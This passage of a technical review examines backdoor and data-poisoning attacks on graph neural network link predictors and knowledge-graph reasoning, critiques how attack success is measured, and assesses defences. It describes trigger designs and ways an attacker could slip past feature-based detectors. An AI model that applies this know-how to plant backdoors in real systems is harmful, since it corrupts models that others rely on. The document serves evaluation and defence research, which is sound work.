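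Most research on attacking knowledge graphs is about poisoning without a trigger. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of two entities and a relation, such as "Paris, capital of, France", and completing it means predicting missing triples. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* introduced the first dedicated poisoning method, which adds or deletes triples to make a chosen fact look more or less plausible after retraining. In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani, Sharma and colleagues review later attacks, none of which has a trigger, and divide them into those that target specific facts and those that lower overall accuracy. Their own attack, which is of the second kind, groups the training triples by the score a model gives them, corrupts some from one group and retrains.

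One reason may be that many models for this task learn a fixed vector for each entity and don't pass messages. As with DeepWalk, a trigger has no effect on these models until someone retrains them. An attacker who has to wait for retraining anyway can poison the target fact directly.

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ROAR, the attack that comes closest to a backdoor. ROAR targets systems that answer queries with several conditions, such as how to mitigate malware that targets BusyBox (a set of software tools) and launches denial-of-service attacks. The system starts from the known entities, follows the query's relations through the embedding space, and returns the entities closest to where it ends up.

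The trigger in ROAR is a pattern of relations in the query. In Xi and colleagues' example, every question about mitigating malware that targets BusyBox gets the answer "credential reset", which doesn't help against some of that malware. The attacker trains a surrogate system on a partial copy of the knowledge graph. They work out which embeddings near BusyBox would produce the wanted answer without changing other answers, then search for a limited number of plausible false facts that would move the embeddings that way. They publish these facts where the knowledge graph's builders will collect them. In a variant, the attacker also plants misleading evidence, for instance by making malware show extra symptoms, so that analysts include that evidence in their queries. In the medical tests, the attack steered the system to the chosen treatment in more than 97% of the target queries.

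Users already ask questions that contain the pattern, so the attacker doesn't need to attach a trigger when the system is in use, unlike in link prediction. But the false facts are about the same entities as the trigger, which blurs the line between a backdoor and targeted poisoning. Answering a query with only one relation amounts to predicting a single link. In that case, the trigger would be the query itself, and the attack would be ordinary poisoning of a chosen fact.

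## How to measure whether an edge-level backdoor worked

Most of the triggers described so far give the two target nodes a new common neighbour. That alone can raise the predicted probability of a link, even in an unpoisoned model, so a high ASR doesn't by itself show a backdoor.

### A new shared neighbour in an unpoisoned model

In an encoder with one round of plain averaging and no learned weights, a node's embedding is the mean of its own feature vector and those of its neighbours. Suppose that $u$ and its three neighbours all have the single feature $e_1$, while $v$ and its three neighbours all have the single feature $e_2$. The embeddings are $e_1$ and $e_2$, their inner product is 0, and the predicted probability of a link is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(0) = 0.50$.

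Now attach a new node $t$ to both. Each embedding becomes the mean of five vectors, and

$$z_u\cdot z_v = \frac{(4e_1+t)\cdot(4e_2+t)}{25} = \frac{4\,e_1\cdot t + 4\,e_2\cdot t + t\cdot t}{25}.$$

If $t$ has 14 features that occur nowhere else, much like the shared trigger node on Cora, only the last term remains. The inner product is $14/25 = 0.56$ and the probability is 0.64. If $t$ instead has the features $e_1 + e_2$, as a bridge node might, the inner product is $(4+4+2)/25 = 0.40$ and the probability is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, both would count as successful attacks, even though the model is untrained.

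Two features are enough because most of the bridge's effect comes from its overlap with existing features. A node with one or two unfamiliar features would have little effect here (one such feature gives $1/25$, or a probability of 0.51).

Learned weights probably widen this difference, because the weights for very rare words stay close to their random starting values in a clean model. With 32 hidden units on Cora and Glorot initialisation, a common way to choose starting weights, the rows for 14 such words have a combined squared length of about 0.6, compared with 14 in the example above. The inner product then rises by only 0.02. The clean model has learned to use a bridge node's words, however, so it should respond strongly to bridges and only weakly to the rare-feature trigger.

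### Bridges work on most pairs without poisoning

In *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction*, Wang and colleagues tested their bridge attack by comparing models trained on poisoned data with clean control models that saw bridges only at test time. Poisoning raised the ASR by approximately 5 to 9 points across the five graphs and four target models.

Since the full attack has an average ASR of 87.8%, bridges alone must succeed on roughly 79% to 83% of target pairs. Poisoning therefore makes the attack succeed on perhaps 30% to 40% of the pairs where the bridge alone would fail. The gain is small but probably real, because the ASR typically varies by 2 to 3 points between runs on the citation graphs, so the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages is about one point.

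On Physics, the bridge attack averages 78.3%, so its ASR without poisoning should be about 69% to 73%. That is apparently higher than two other attacks achieved with poisoning in the same experiments, where the shared trigger node reached 66.7% and Link-Backdoor reached 41.4%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the high ASR without poisoning as a sign that the trigger is robust and transferable, which is a fair description of the trigger. But the high ASR also means that most of the attack's success comes from evasion, so an attacker who can attach bridges at test time may have little reason to add 2,108 of them to the training graph first.

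### Defining the gain due to poisoning

Let $R$ be the share of target pairs that a model predicts as linked. Use $c$ for the clean model and $b$ for the backdoored one, and 0 or 1 for the trigger's absence or presence. The ASR over all target pairs is $R_{b1}$, the clean-model control is $R_{c1}$, and the gain due to poisoning is

$$\text{gain} = R_{b1} - R_{c1}.$$

The two rates without a trigger matter as well. Here is an invented example:

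| Model | No trigger | Trigger attached | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 80% | 70 points |
| Backdoored | 35% | 88% | 53 points |

The gain is 8 points, but the backdoored model also predicts far more links when there is no trigger. The false labels may simply have made it more likely to predict links in general, so these figures are no evidence that it learned to recognise the trigger.

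This kind of change can leave AUC the same, because adding the same amount to every inner product doesn't alter the ranking. Suppose training gives every embedding an extra coordinate of 0.7. All inner products rise by 0.49, and every pair that scored between −0.49 and 0 moves above the threshold. The ASR goes up, but the BPD is zero.

Increases in percentage points are also hard to compare, because a rate that starts at 35% has less room to rise than one that starts lower. It's better to compare the average increase in the inner product. Ideally, each model's increase should be divided by the spread of its scores, because poisoned training may stretch them all.

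### The control should change only the weights

Poisoning changes both the model's weights and the graph it makes predictions on. This is easy to overlook in a transductive setting, where the triggers from training are still in the graph at test time.

Suppose the shared trigger node on Cora links to both ends of 27 poisoned pairs that have no nodes in common. When the attacker attaches it to a new pair, it has 56 neighbours. In a clean copy of the graph, it would have only two. In a one-layer GCN, the positive term it adds to the pair's inner product would be 19 times as large in the clean copy, so a control that used that copy would understate how much the poisoning helped.

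An experimenter can isolate what the model learned by running the clean model's weights on the poisoned graph. This is possible because the weight matrices of a GCN don't depend on the number of nodes. Running the same weights on the clean graph instead shows what an attacker could achieve without poisoning.

Triggers fitted with gradients also need to be refitted to a clean model and tested there. Link-Backdoor's trigger is fitted to the model under attack, so it may work poorly on a separately trained clean model. If a trigger refitted to the clean model works as well as the original does on the attacked model, the attacker doesn't need to poison the training data.

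A placebo trigger would show how specific the backdoor is. For the shared node, the placebo could be a new node with 14 randomly chosen features, attached to target pairs when testing the backdoored model. If the placebo works nearly as well, the model has learned to respond to new common neighbours in general.

### What the other experiments can tell

Zheng and colleagues ran no clean-model control for Link-Backdoor. Their random trigger can't serve as one, because they trained the target model on it too. On Cora with GAE, the random trigger had an ASR of 77.38% and the fitted trigger had 81.25%. The difference of 3.87 points measures the benefit of fitting. The baselines in *Dyn-Backdoor* have the same limitation, because all three triggers went into the training data.

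*A backdoor attack against link prediction tasks with graph neural networks* (Dai and Sun, 2024), an earlier version of the work by Sun and colleagues, introduced the shared trigger node. Its experiments include poisoning rates from 0.2% to 5%, but not the 0% rate that would have served as a control.

The rates they did test give some indirect evidence. In the revised results for Cora, the ASR against ARVGA rises from 74.82% at the lowest rate to 94.72% at the highest, and poisoning probably accounts for at least that rise of roughly 20 points. For GAE, the ASR starts at 95.39% and rises by only 4.4 points, so the results don't show how much a clean model would respond to the trigger.

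Varying the trigger's size is less informative, because giving the trigger node more features generally makes its vector longer in clean and poisoned models alike. The ASR could therefore rise with trigger size even if the model had learned nothing about the trigger.

### A success at 0.5 can still be a weak prediction

Papers usually count a triggered pair as a success if the model gives it a probability above 0.5. Zheng and colleagues also report the average probability among successful pairs, and for Link-Backdoor on Cora with GAE it is only 0.61. Over the 20 combinations of graph and model that don't involve GIC, the average is 0.60, and only one exceeds 0.65. (On GIC it reaches 0.98 on Cora and above 0.99 on Cora_ML and Citeseer, but there the attack also does much more damage to clean accuracy.)

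These averages limit how high the ASR can be at stricter thresholds. If every successful pair scores at least 0.5 and the average is 0.6125, then at most $0.1125/0.2 = 56\%$ of the successful pairs can score 0.7 or more. The ASR on Cora with GAE is 81.25% at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't be higher than 46% at 0.7. On Pubmed with GAE, where successful pairs average 0.555, the ASR falls from 76.80% to at most 21%. This calculation assumes the distribution most favourable to the attacker, so the true values could be much lower.

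Whether 0.61 is low depends on how the model scores real links. If most of them also score around 0.6, the attack has worked. A fixed threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning for an inner-product decoder, so it makes more sense to choose the threshold on validation data, for instance as the score that only 1% of non-links exceed.

Even that may be too lenient. Cora has about 3.67 million node pairs, 5,429 of them linked. A threshold that lets through 1% of the non-links produces about 36,600 false predictions, nearly seven for every real link. Anyone using such a model to find missing links would look only at the top of the ranking. To be among the first 1,000 unlinked pairs, a target pair has to outscore 99.97% of the others.

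Many applications rank candidates separately for each node. A node in Cora has about 2,700 possible new partners, so $v$ must score higher than about 99.6% of them to appear among the first ten suggestions for $u$. The experimenter has to recalculate all of $u$'s scores with the trigger attached, because the trigger changes $u$'s embedding, which affects its score with every other node. The target pair's predicted probability can rise while $v$ falls in the ranking, if $u$'s other scores rise more. The recommendation attack SNT-BA is evaluated on top-ten lists, but the static link-prediction attacks have no comparable results.

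### Which pairs go into the denominator

The ASR is a fraction, and the attack papers divide by different things. The table also shows which of the other measurements they include.

| | Link-Backdoor | Shared node | Bridge nodes | Dyn-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR denominator | Target pairs the clean model predicts correctly | All triggered target pairs | All triggered target pairs | Time steps the clean model predicts correctly |
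| Clean model tested with the trigger | No | No | Yes | No |
| Backdoored model's link rate on targets without the trigger | No | No | No | No |
| Mean score of successful targets | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Spread between runs | No | No | Yes | No |

Suppose the clean model already predicts a share $f$ of the target pairs to be linked, and these predictions don't change when the attacker attaches the trigger. If the trigger flips a share $s$ of the remaining pairs, the two static definitions give

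$$\text{ASR}_{\text{correct}} = s, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{all}} = f + (1-f)s.$$

With $f = 30\%$ and $s = 50\%$, the same attack has an ASR of 50% by the first definition and 65% by the second. The difference is much smaller for very successful attacks. At $s = 98\%$, the second definition gives 98.6%. Converting one measure into the other requires $f$, which none of the three static attack papers reports.

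*Dyn-Backdoor* averages the success rates of individual target links to get the attack success rate (ASR), so a link with one eligible time step counts as much as a link with ten. If an attack changes the only eligible prediction for one link and two of ten for another, the ASR is 60%, even though the attack changed three of 11 predictions.

The targets in *Dyn-Backdoor* make the test usefully hard because the clean model is confident about all of them, but there are only 50 for each goal. If the attack's result on a given target is mostly the same at every time step, an ASR of 90% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

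Target pairs should also be separate from the pairs used for poisoning. If a test included the poisoned pairs with their false links still in place, it would partly measure whether the model had memorized its training labels. Dai and Sun use the term "target node pairs" for both, and Wang and colleagues use the same symbol for the poisoned set and for the pairs in the attacker's objective. Dai and Sun's illustration shows a different pair at test time, so this may just be loose wording, but the definition should make the separation explicit.

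If the attack uses a shared trigger node, the test pairs shouldn't contain any node from a poisoned pair, because those nodes are already linked to the trigger.

### When the backdoored model seems better than the clean one

In Dai and Sun's revised results at a poisoning rate of 1%, eight of the 16 BPD values are negative, and the average is −0.12 points. On Cora with GAE, the backdoored model's AUC is 1.30 points higher than the clean model's. These negative values are surprising because false labels would not normally help a model rank real links, so one would expect the BPD to be zero or slightly positive.

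If something unrelated to the attack can produce a BPD of −1.30, it can presumably also produce one of +1.30. Individual BPDs below one point are therefore weak evidence of whether the attack harms the model, and a BPD that is a few tenths lower doesn't show that one attack is stealthier than another.

Repeating the measurement helps only if the repetitions are independent. Dai and Sun tried five trigger sizes on Cora, and the BPD stayed between −1.27 and −1.38 for GAE and between −0.69 and −0.72 for ARGA. Independent training runs would probably vary more than this. Dai and Sun may have compared every version with the same clean result and reused the same random seeds. In that case, one unusually low clean AUC would explain all five negative values for GAE.

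A small test set also makes the AUC less precise. Setting aside 10% of Cora's links gives a test set of 543 links and usually as many non-links. At an AUC of 91%, the standard error from one random test set is about 0.9 points. Testing both models on the same pairs cancels much of this error, and averaging over several splits reduces it further.

Wang and colleagues do report standard deviations, so we can estimate standard errors for their results. On Cora with GAE, the BPD is 1.28 points for the bridge attack and 0.94 for the shared node. The difference of 0.34 points is smaller than its standard error of about 0.36, so there is no good evidence that the shared node does less damage. But the bridge attack's BPD is more than five standard errors above zero, which suggests that it causes some harm on this graph.

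### One percent of what?

Dai and Sun divide the number of poisoned pairs by the number of nodes. Wang and colleagues divide it by the number of training links. With 85% of the links used for training, the same 1% means:

| Graph | Pairs at 1% of nodes | Pairs at 1% of training links | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27 | 46 | 1.7 |
| Citeseer | 33 | 40 | 1.2 |
| Pubmed | 197 | 377 | 1.9 |
| CS | 183 | 696 | 3.8 |
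| Physics | 345 | 2,108 | 6.1 |

The ratio is 0.425 times the mean number of neighbours, so the two definitions give similar numbers of poisoned pairs on sparse graphs and very different numbers on dense ones. This complicates any claim about which kind of graph is easier to attack, because a rate based on links adds more poisoned pairs per node as density increases, while a rate based on nodes keeps that number constant.

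The difference also matters when Dai and Sun compare their attack at 1% with Link-Backdoor at 10%, because the budgets differ by more than a factor of ten. On Cora, Link-Backdoor's example command uses 540 poisoned pairs, 20 times as many as the 27 in the shared-node attack. If the 10% also refers to links on CS, the factor there is about 45.

Even the number of pairs doesn't fully describe the budget, because the attacks also add different numbers of nodes and trigger links. On Physics, the shared-node attack adds up to 690 trigger links, and the bridge attack adds 4,216.

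### Two very different results on Physics

Reported results differ most for the shared trigger node on large graphs. The table gives its mean ASR over GAE, VGAE, ARGA and ARVGA at a poisoning rate of 1%, from Dai and Sun's revised results and Wang and colleagues' re-implementation.

| Graph | Original | Re-implementation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.0% | 90.4% | 5.6 points |
| Citeseer | 99.6% | 91.6% | 8.0 points |
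| CS | 97.1% | 77.2% | 19.9 points |
| Physics | 98.7% | 66.7% | 32.0 points |

With GAE alone, the gap is 25.5 points on CS and 35.3 points on Physics. The re-implementation's results on Physics vary by 4 to 5 points between runs, so chance can't explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the trigger's rare features, which don't match those of its neighbours. That could explain why the attack does worse on large graphs in their experiments. It doesn't explain why Dai and Sun found no such decline with the same kind of trigger, so something in the set-up must differ.

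The most obvious possible explanation for the gaps is how the pairs were selected. The re-implementation may have chosen them at random, and random selection weakened the original attack mainly on CS and Physics, the two graphs with the largest gaps.

The poisoning base could make this worse. If the re-implementation used 1% of the training links, the 2,108 random pairs on Physics would give the shared node almost 4,000 neighbours, compared with about 680 for 345 random pairs. In a one-layer GCN, the positive term that the trigger adds to a new pair's inner product would then be nearly six times smaller. The model would also see more poisoned examples, so it isn't clear whether the larger budget would strengthen or weaken the attack.

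The two groups may also have tested different kinds of pairs. According to Dai and Sun, most unlinked pairs in Cora and Citeseer have sparse features, but most of those in CS and Physics don't. If they chose their test pairs for sparse features too, the original ASR would be too high on CS and Physics, the two graphs where the gap is large. We can't tell from their definition of the ASR whether they did.

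Early stopping might also contribute. Wang and colleagues stop training once the validation loss has not improved for 20 epochs, whereas the original experiments ran for a fixed 200 iterations. A model could reach that stopping point on ordinary links before the weights for the trigger's rare words have grown enough. Wang and colleagues' wider hidden layer, with 128 units instead of Dai and Sun's 32, might partly compensate, since the same change in each weight produces a longer vector. Recording the ASR every few epochs would show whether early stopping matters.

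The shared node seems to reach an ASR of around 90% or more on Cora and Citeseer. For Physics, the available results are consistent with anything from about 65% to nearly 100%. An experimenter could narrow this range with fairly little work by running one implementation on all four combinations of sparse or random pairs for poisoning and sparse or random pairs for testing. Adding the clean-model control would show how much of each result is due to the backdoor.

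### A checklist for a sound evaluation

1. **Train in matched pairs.** For each run, train a clean and a backdoored model with the same split, random seed and stopping rule. Do at least ten runs and publish the result of each.
2. **Fix the target pairs in advance.** Draw several hundred from the unlinked pairs at large, and exclude any node that occurs in a poisoned pair. With 543 pairs, an ASR of 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone.
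3. **Report all four rates.** Test the clean and backdoored models on the same pairs, with and without the trigger. Give the gain with a confidence interval, and count how many pairs succeed only with the clean model and how many only with the backdoored one.
4. **Keep the graph constant.** Run the clean model's weights on the poisoned graph to isolate learning, and then on the clean graph to see what pure evasion achieves. Refit any gradient-based trigger to the clean model as an additional test.
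5. **Try a placebo.** Attach a node with the same number of links and features but different content to the target pairs in the backdoored model.
6. **Use realistic thresholds and ranks.** Set the threshold on clean validation data, keep it the same for both models, and report how often the target enters the top ten or top 100 candidates for its node.
7. **State the ASR's denominator.** Give the number of target pairs, and the number that the clean model already predicted to be linked.
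8. **Give the budget in absolute numbers.** List the poisoned pairs, new nodes, trigger links and false links in training, and what the attacker has to add for each later use.
9. **Check for damage that AUC misses.** Alongside the paired BPD, report the share of ordinary non-links that each model predicts as linked. For a shared trigger, also score the pairs among its neighbours that the attacker never chose.

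## How to detect and remove an edge-level backdoor

A defender who trains a link predictor can look for a backdoor in the graph's links, the node features, the embeddings and the trained weights, but someone who buys a trained model may have only its weights. Published triggers leave different traces, so a check that detects one may miss another.

### Traces in the links

The table shows what three attacks would add to Cora at a poisoning rate of 1%, calculated from their designs. The rate is a percentage of nodes for the shared trigger node attack, of training links for the bridge attack and of all links for Link-Backdoor. The added links include the false ones between poisoned pairs. Link-Backdoor has two rows because it's unclear whether all pairs share the same new nodes.

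| Trigger | New nodes | Neighbours of each new node | Links added | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared node, no overlap between pairs | 1 | 54 | 81 | 27 triangles that meet at one node |
| Shared node, greatest overlap | 1 | 8 | 35 | Nine nodes, almost all linked to one another |
| Bridge nodes | 46 | 2 | 138 | 46 triangles |
| Link-Backdoor, separate triggers | 108 | 3 | 324 | 54 groups of four nodes, all linked to one another |
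| Link-Backdoor, shared trigger | 2 | up to 109 | up to 271 | Two hubs with the same neighbours |

*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* calls the shared node a high-degree outlier that basic anomaly detection could remove, though it doesn't test a detector on it. The description is fair for Cora if the poisoned pairs don't overlap, because the trigger then has 54 neighbours, while the average node has 4.0. Cora's nodes have 10,858 neighbours in total, so only about 200 of them can have 54 or more. An inspector who sorts the nodes by number of neighbours, highest first, will therefore find the trigger within about the first 200. But if the pairs overlap so much that the trigger has only eight neighbours, more than 1,300 nodes could come before it.

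In that case, the evidence of the attack is in the trigger's neighbours. The 27 false links all run between the same eight papers, so each paper gains about seven false links and one link to the trigger. A paper that had four neighbours now has about 12, and nearly all the new neighbours are linked to each other. Searching for small, dense groups of papers with few words would be more useful than searching for hubs.

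Bridge nodes are harder to find this way because papers with two neighbours are common. A possible test is to find each node whose only two neighbours are linked to each other, delete the node and that link, and score the two neighbours as a pair again. A poisoned pair should then score very low, since the attack chooses the pairs that a clean model rates least likely to be linked. Many genuine links will also score low, so the test would identify suspects but not prove that they were poisoned. Records of when each node was added would shorten the list of suspects.

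### Traces in the features

The shared trigger node has the rarest 1% of Cora's words and no others. Because these words have the smallest counts, they make up less than 1% of all word occurrences in the graph. A defender could compute what share of each node's words is very rare. The trigger would score 100%, and hardly any real paper with 14 words would come close. (The trigger raises each word's count by one, so the cut-off should be a little above 1%.)

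An attacker could get around this check fairly easily. In Dai and Sun's experiments, a trigger with about three rare words still had an ASR of 96% against GAE on Cora. Adding 15 common words to three rare ones would lower the share of rare words to 17% and shouldn't weaken the trigger much.

Bridge nodes tend to have unusually many words. In the earlier example, where eight papers had 30 words each, the bridge had about 96. Comparing each node's word count with the average of its neighbours would expose such a bridge, but the attacker could evade this check by drawing fewer words.

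### Feature noise is a weak defence

Zheng and colleagues tested one defence against Link-Backdoor. They randomly changed 10% of the injected nodes' features when the attacker used the trigger. The attack success rate fell by an average of 8.26 points across five graphs, with drops of 5.46 points on Cora, 7.81 on Citeseer and 3.80 on Pubmed. If the average gives each graph equal weight, the drops on the other two must average about 12 points.

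The test assumes that the defender knows which nodes the attacker injected, but a defender who knew that could delete them. The noise also doesn't change the trigger's links, and it leaves most of the trigger's features intact. If it flips 10% of all feature entries, a Cora node with 14 words loses one or two of them and gains about 142 random ones.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on bridge nodes but applied the noise to the whole graph, and the ASR fell only slightly. They explain that random changes rarely touch the bridges and that message passing soon smooths out their effect. But flipping 10% of all feature entries would change about 143 entries on every node in Cora, including every bridge. The explanation makes more sense if they instead changed the features of 10% of the nodes.

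The only result reported for this test is the attack success rate (ASR). If the noise really covered 10% of all entries, an average Cora paper would have gone from 18 words to nearly nine times as many, most of them random. That would presumably badly damage ordinary predictions, so even a large fall in ASR wouldn't have made this a good defence.

### Why filtering by similarity made the bridge attack stronger

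Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the graph before training. They deleted the 2% of links whose endpoints had the lowest cosine similarity and added the same number of links between similar nodes. This raised the attack success rate on every graph and model.

Their explanation is that the filter strengthens homophily, which the bridge attack exploits. The filter keeps a bridge's links because the bridge shares many words with both of its neighbours. On Cora, deleting 2% of links removes about 95, enough to include all 92 links of the 46 bridges, but the filter mostly deleted other links.

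Some of those deletions probably helped the attacker. If a node had three neighbours before the attack, a bridge's contribution to it has a weight of 0.26, not counting the false link. If the filter then deletes one of the three, the weight rises to 0.29. The added links also make the model rely more on similarity, and some may connect bridges to more nearby nodes.

The false links between poisoned pairs may also have affected the ASR. They join dissimilar nodes, so the filter should delete many of them. If the training code took its labels from the filtered graph, this would remove part of the poison and the ASR should fall. But if the pairs kept their "linked" labels, the model would have to learn to predict a link between nodes with no edge between them, as it does when the attacker later uses the trigger. This could explain some of the increase, but the paper doesn't say how the code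 handled the labels.

The filter might work better against the shared trigger node, because its rare words give it almost no similarity to its neighbours. Nobody seems to have tested this, but results from node classification are consistent with it. Pan, Chen and colleagues found that deleting dissimilar links reduced GTA's ASR on Cora from 99.8% to 20.6%. Against UGBA, whose triggers resemble their targets, the same defence reduced the ASR only from 99.6% to 97.3%, and on Pubmed the ASR rose slightly.

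### What plots of graphs and embeddings can't show

Both attack papers use pictures as evidence of stealth. Zheng and colleagues drew the graphs with and without the trigger and found them similar. They also report that the two or three injected nodes of a single trigger make up only 0.05% of the graph on average, but the training data contained hundreds of poisoned pairs.

Wang and colleagues plotted the node embeddings for Citeseer with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The bridges were scattered across the plot, so the team concluded that the attack would be hard to detect by clustering or visualisation.

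The bridges did not form a cluster, which is unsurprising because each one imitates a different neighbourhood. A defender needs to know whether a bridge differs from the real nodes around it, for example in its number of words, and a two-dimensional plot of 64-dimensional embeddings can easily hide such a difference.

A trigger node's own embedding can also look normal even when the node has a large effect on other nodes' embeddings. In the earlier one-layer example, a shared node with 54 other neighbours needs a vector $x_tW$ of length 34 to add 4 to a new pair's inner product. Message passing gives this vector a weight of only $1/57$ in the trigger's own embedding, so its length there is 0.6, compared with 2.0 in each target node's embedding. A defender should therefore also check the vectors before message passing.

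Neither paper reports how many trigger nodes a detector finds or how many ordinary nodes it flags by mistake. False alarms matter because poisoned nodes are rare. If a detector found 90% of the 46 bridges on Cora and wrongly flagged 5% of the real papers, it would flag about 41 bridges and 135 papers, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false.

### Traces in the trained weights

The backdoor with rare words should be visible in the model's weights. In a clean model, the weight rows for very rare words stay close to their starting values. With 32 hidden units on Cora, each of these rows has a length of about 0.2. In the one-layer example, the 14 rows for the trigger's words would each need a length of about 2.4, even if they all pointed in the same direction.

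A defender could plot the length of each word's row in the weight matrix against the number of nodes that have the word, and look for rare words with long rows. This requires only the weights and the word counts, but nobody appears to have tried it in published tests. A two-layer model can split the amplification between its two weight matrices, so the contrast may be smaller than in this example.

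The check wouldn't find the bridge attack, which uses common words. Searching for a new neighbour that makes the model link almost any two nodes wouldn't help either. Bridges already work on most pairs in a clean model, so the search would succeed whether or not someone had poisoned the training data.

### A defence that looks for predictable and influential nodes

Researchers have developed stronger detectors for node classification. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, start from the idea that a trigger must have a strong influence on its target. The attacker can get this influence from many trigger nodes that work together or from a few powerful ones. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, looks for both:

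1. Hide a node's features and let an autoencoder reconstruct them from the surrounding graph. The internal score is 1 divided by the reconstruction error. A high score means that the node is unusually easy to predict, as the nodes of a repeated trigger pattern tend to be.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hide the node's features again, and measure how much the predicted class probabilities of its neighbours change. The average change is the external score.
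3. Combine the two scores and pass them along the links, so that suspicion spreads from trigger nodes to their targets. Rank the labelled nodes and cut the list at the largest gap between consecutive scores within the top 10%.
4. Keep groups of at least five suspicious nodes with the same label, and search their surroundings for the trigger nodes.
5. Retrain without the suspicious nodes, while also training the model not to predict the attacker's class for them.

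Yang and colleagues tested the PRAETORIAN defence on four graphs against four attacks, including GTA and UGBA. The average ASR fell from 85.0% to 0.55%. The defence found 91.2% of the trigger nodes, and 98.6% of the nodes it flagged were trigger nodes. On graphs without an attack, it flagged no nodes in Cora or Flickr, an average of 2.2 in Pubmed, and 3.2 in a citation graph with 169,343 nodes. The work on link prediction lacks figures like these.

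The two scores complement each other, but it is hard to predict which will work better on a given graph. When each was used alone on the large citation graph, the internal score found 91% of UGBA's trigger nodes and the external score found none. On Pubmed, the internal score found 19% and the external score 92%.

PRAETORIAN can sometimes detect triggers that consist of one node. When the DPGBA attack used one-node triggers with changed labels on Cora, PRAETORIAN found 88% of them and reduced the ASR to 0.09%. In a clean-label version, which poisoned only nodes already in the target class, it found only 26% and reduced the ASR from 53.7% to 18.1%. This suggests that clean-label attacks on links, such as CL-Link, might also be harder to detect.

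### A defence that looks for nodes that don't fit

Pan, Chen and colleagues propose CoGBD, a defence based on the claim that backdoors lower feature homophily, their measure of how similar a node is to its neighbours taken together. The claim held on average for all the attacks they measured, but the difference was sometimes small. On the large citation graph, clean nodes averaged 0.835 and UGBA's trigger nodes averaged 0.800. SPEAR, an attack that changes only the features of existing nodes, lowered the value for its targets from 0.814 to 0.085 on that graph, but only from 0.320 to 0.310 on Flickr.

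They also offer a proof that every effective backdoor has this effect, but it assumes that the direction in which the attacker pushes a node conflicts with the features of its neighbours. For triggers made of added nodes and links, the proof assumes that similarity falls by some margin, which is almost the conclusion itself. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the proof.

CoGBD trains an autoencoder to reconstruct each node's features and those of its neighbours, and to predict the node's features from its surroundings. It flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It then cuts the links of suspected trigger nodes and trains the classifier to be less confident about the labels of suspected targets. (The paper's formula for a node's suspicion score falls as the error rises, although the explanation needs it to rise, so anyone who reimplements the defence should check the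 sign.)

CoGBD reduced the attack success rate to below 3% in 15 of 16 combinations of attack and graph, and to 7.3% in the other. On the large citation graph, it found all of UGBA's trigger nodes and 91% of its targets. But CoGBD always flags 3% of nodes, which was about 4,100 on that graph, and roughly 1,900 of those must have been clean. It would also flag 3% of the nodes in an unattacked graph, so a defender can't use it to determine whether there is a backdoor.

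Comparisons between such defences depend heavily on the set-up. Both papers tested RIGBD, which deletes links at random, against GTA on the large citation graph, with 565 targets and three trigger nodes each. The ASR was 0% in Pan, Chen and colleagues' experiments but 94.6% in Yang and colleagues'. Neither paper's near-perfect results for its own defence are therefore a safe guide to how that defence would perform in other set-ups.

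### Would they catch a trigger that matches its neighbours?

Neither paper tests link prediction, so what follows is inference.

CoGBD should easily flag a shared node made of rare words, because it has almost nothing in common with its neighbours. A bridge may have the opposite problem of fitting in too well. Take the eight papers with 30 words each again, and suppose that $u$ and its three neighbours have five words in common, that $v$ and its three neighbours have five others in common, and that every other word occurs only once. The feature homophily of $u$ is then 0.25 before the attack. The bridge, with its 96 words, has a value of about 0.41:

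$$\frac{x_t\cdot(x_u+x_v)}{\lVert x_t\rVert\,\lVert x_u+x_v\rVert} \approx \frac{31.5}{9.8 \times 7.7} \approx 0.41.$$

A detector that looks only for low homophily would miss the bridge. One that also looked for unusually high homophily could find it, but the attacker could adapt by keeping a random 30 of the 96 words. The bridge's homophily would then be about 0.23, close to that of a real paper, and its word count would be normal too. This would probably weaken the attack only slightly, since bridges with an average number of completely random words still had an ASR of 82% to 83% on Citeseer.

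PRAETORIAN's internal score seems better suited to the original bridge, because it flags nodes whose features are easy to predict from their surroundings. CoGBD flags almost the opposite, so making a trigger more like its neighbours reduces its error in CoGBD but may raise its internal score in PRAETORIAN. However, each bridge is a new random draw, so the autoencoder has no repeated pattern to memorise, and real papers in a strongly homophilic graph are also easy to predict.

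The external score would need a new definition for links, such as how much the predicted link probabilities between a node's neighbours change when that node's features are hidden. Hiding the features of a shared trigger node could affect every pair of its neighbours, which should stand out, but hiding those of a bridge would affect only one pair. The direct false link would also have to be ignored, or it might keep the pair's predicted probability high. Even then, a genuine paper that is the only connection between two others could have just as much influence, because clean models respond strongly to such neighbours.

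PRAETORIAN's grouping step also doesn't work for link prediction. In node classification, a group of suspicious nodes with the same label points to the attacker's target class. In link prediction, every known link has the label "linked", so the label doesn't distinguish suspicious links from ordinary ones.

### A watermark as a test of persistence

A defender who can't find the trigger might still try to remove the backdoor, for example by training the model further on clean data. The best evidence on whether this works comes from watermarking. *GENIE* (Bachina, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor in a link predictor so that the owner can prove it if someone steals the model.

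For a GCN, the model's owner picks 4% to 15% of the nodes at random and gives them all the same secret feature vector. The owner then inverts the links among these nodes by removing the existing links and connecting the pairs that had none. Training alternates between an update on ordinary data and an update on these trigger pairs. If a suspect model predicts the inverted links, the owner has evidence of theft.

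Hundreds of nodes may share an identical feature vector, so this trigger isn't meant to be hidden from anyone who can see the features. It also requires control of training. When Bachina and colleagues only mixed the trigger pairs into the ordinary training data, the watermark failed on the larger graphs. The results still apply to a malicious model supplier, who has the same control over training as the owner.

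Backdoors can also work on models without inner-product decoders. The watermark worked on GCNs with a learned decoder, on SEAL, which classifies the subgraph around each pair, and on NeoGNN, which uses information about overlapping neighbourhoods. Ordinary AUC fell by less than two points in every case.

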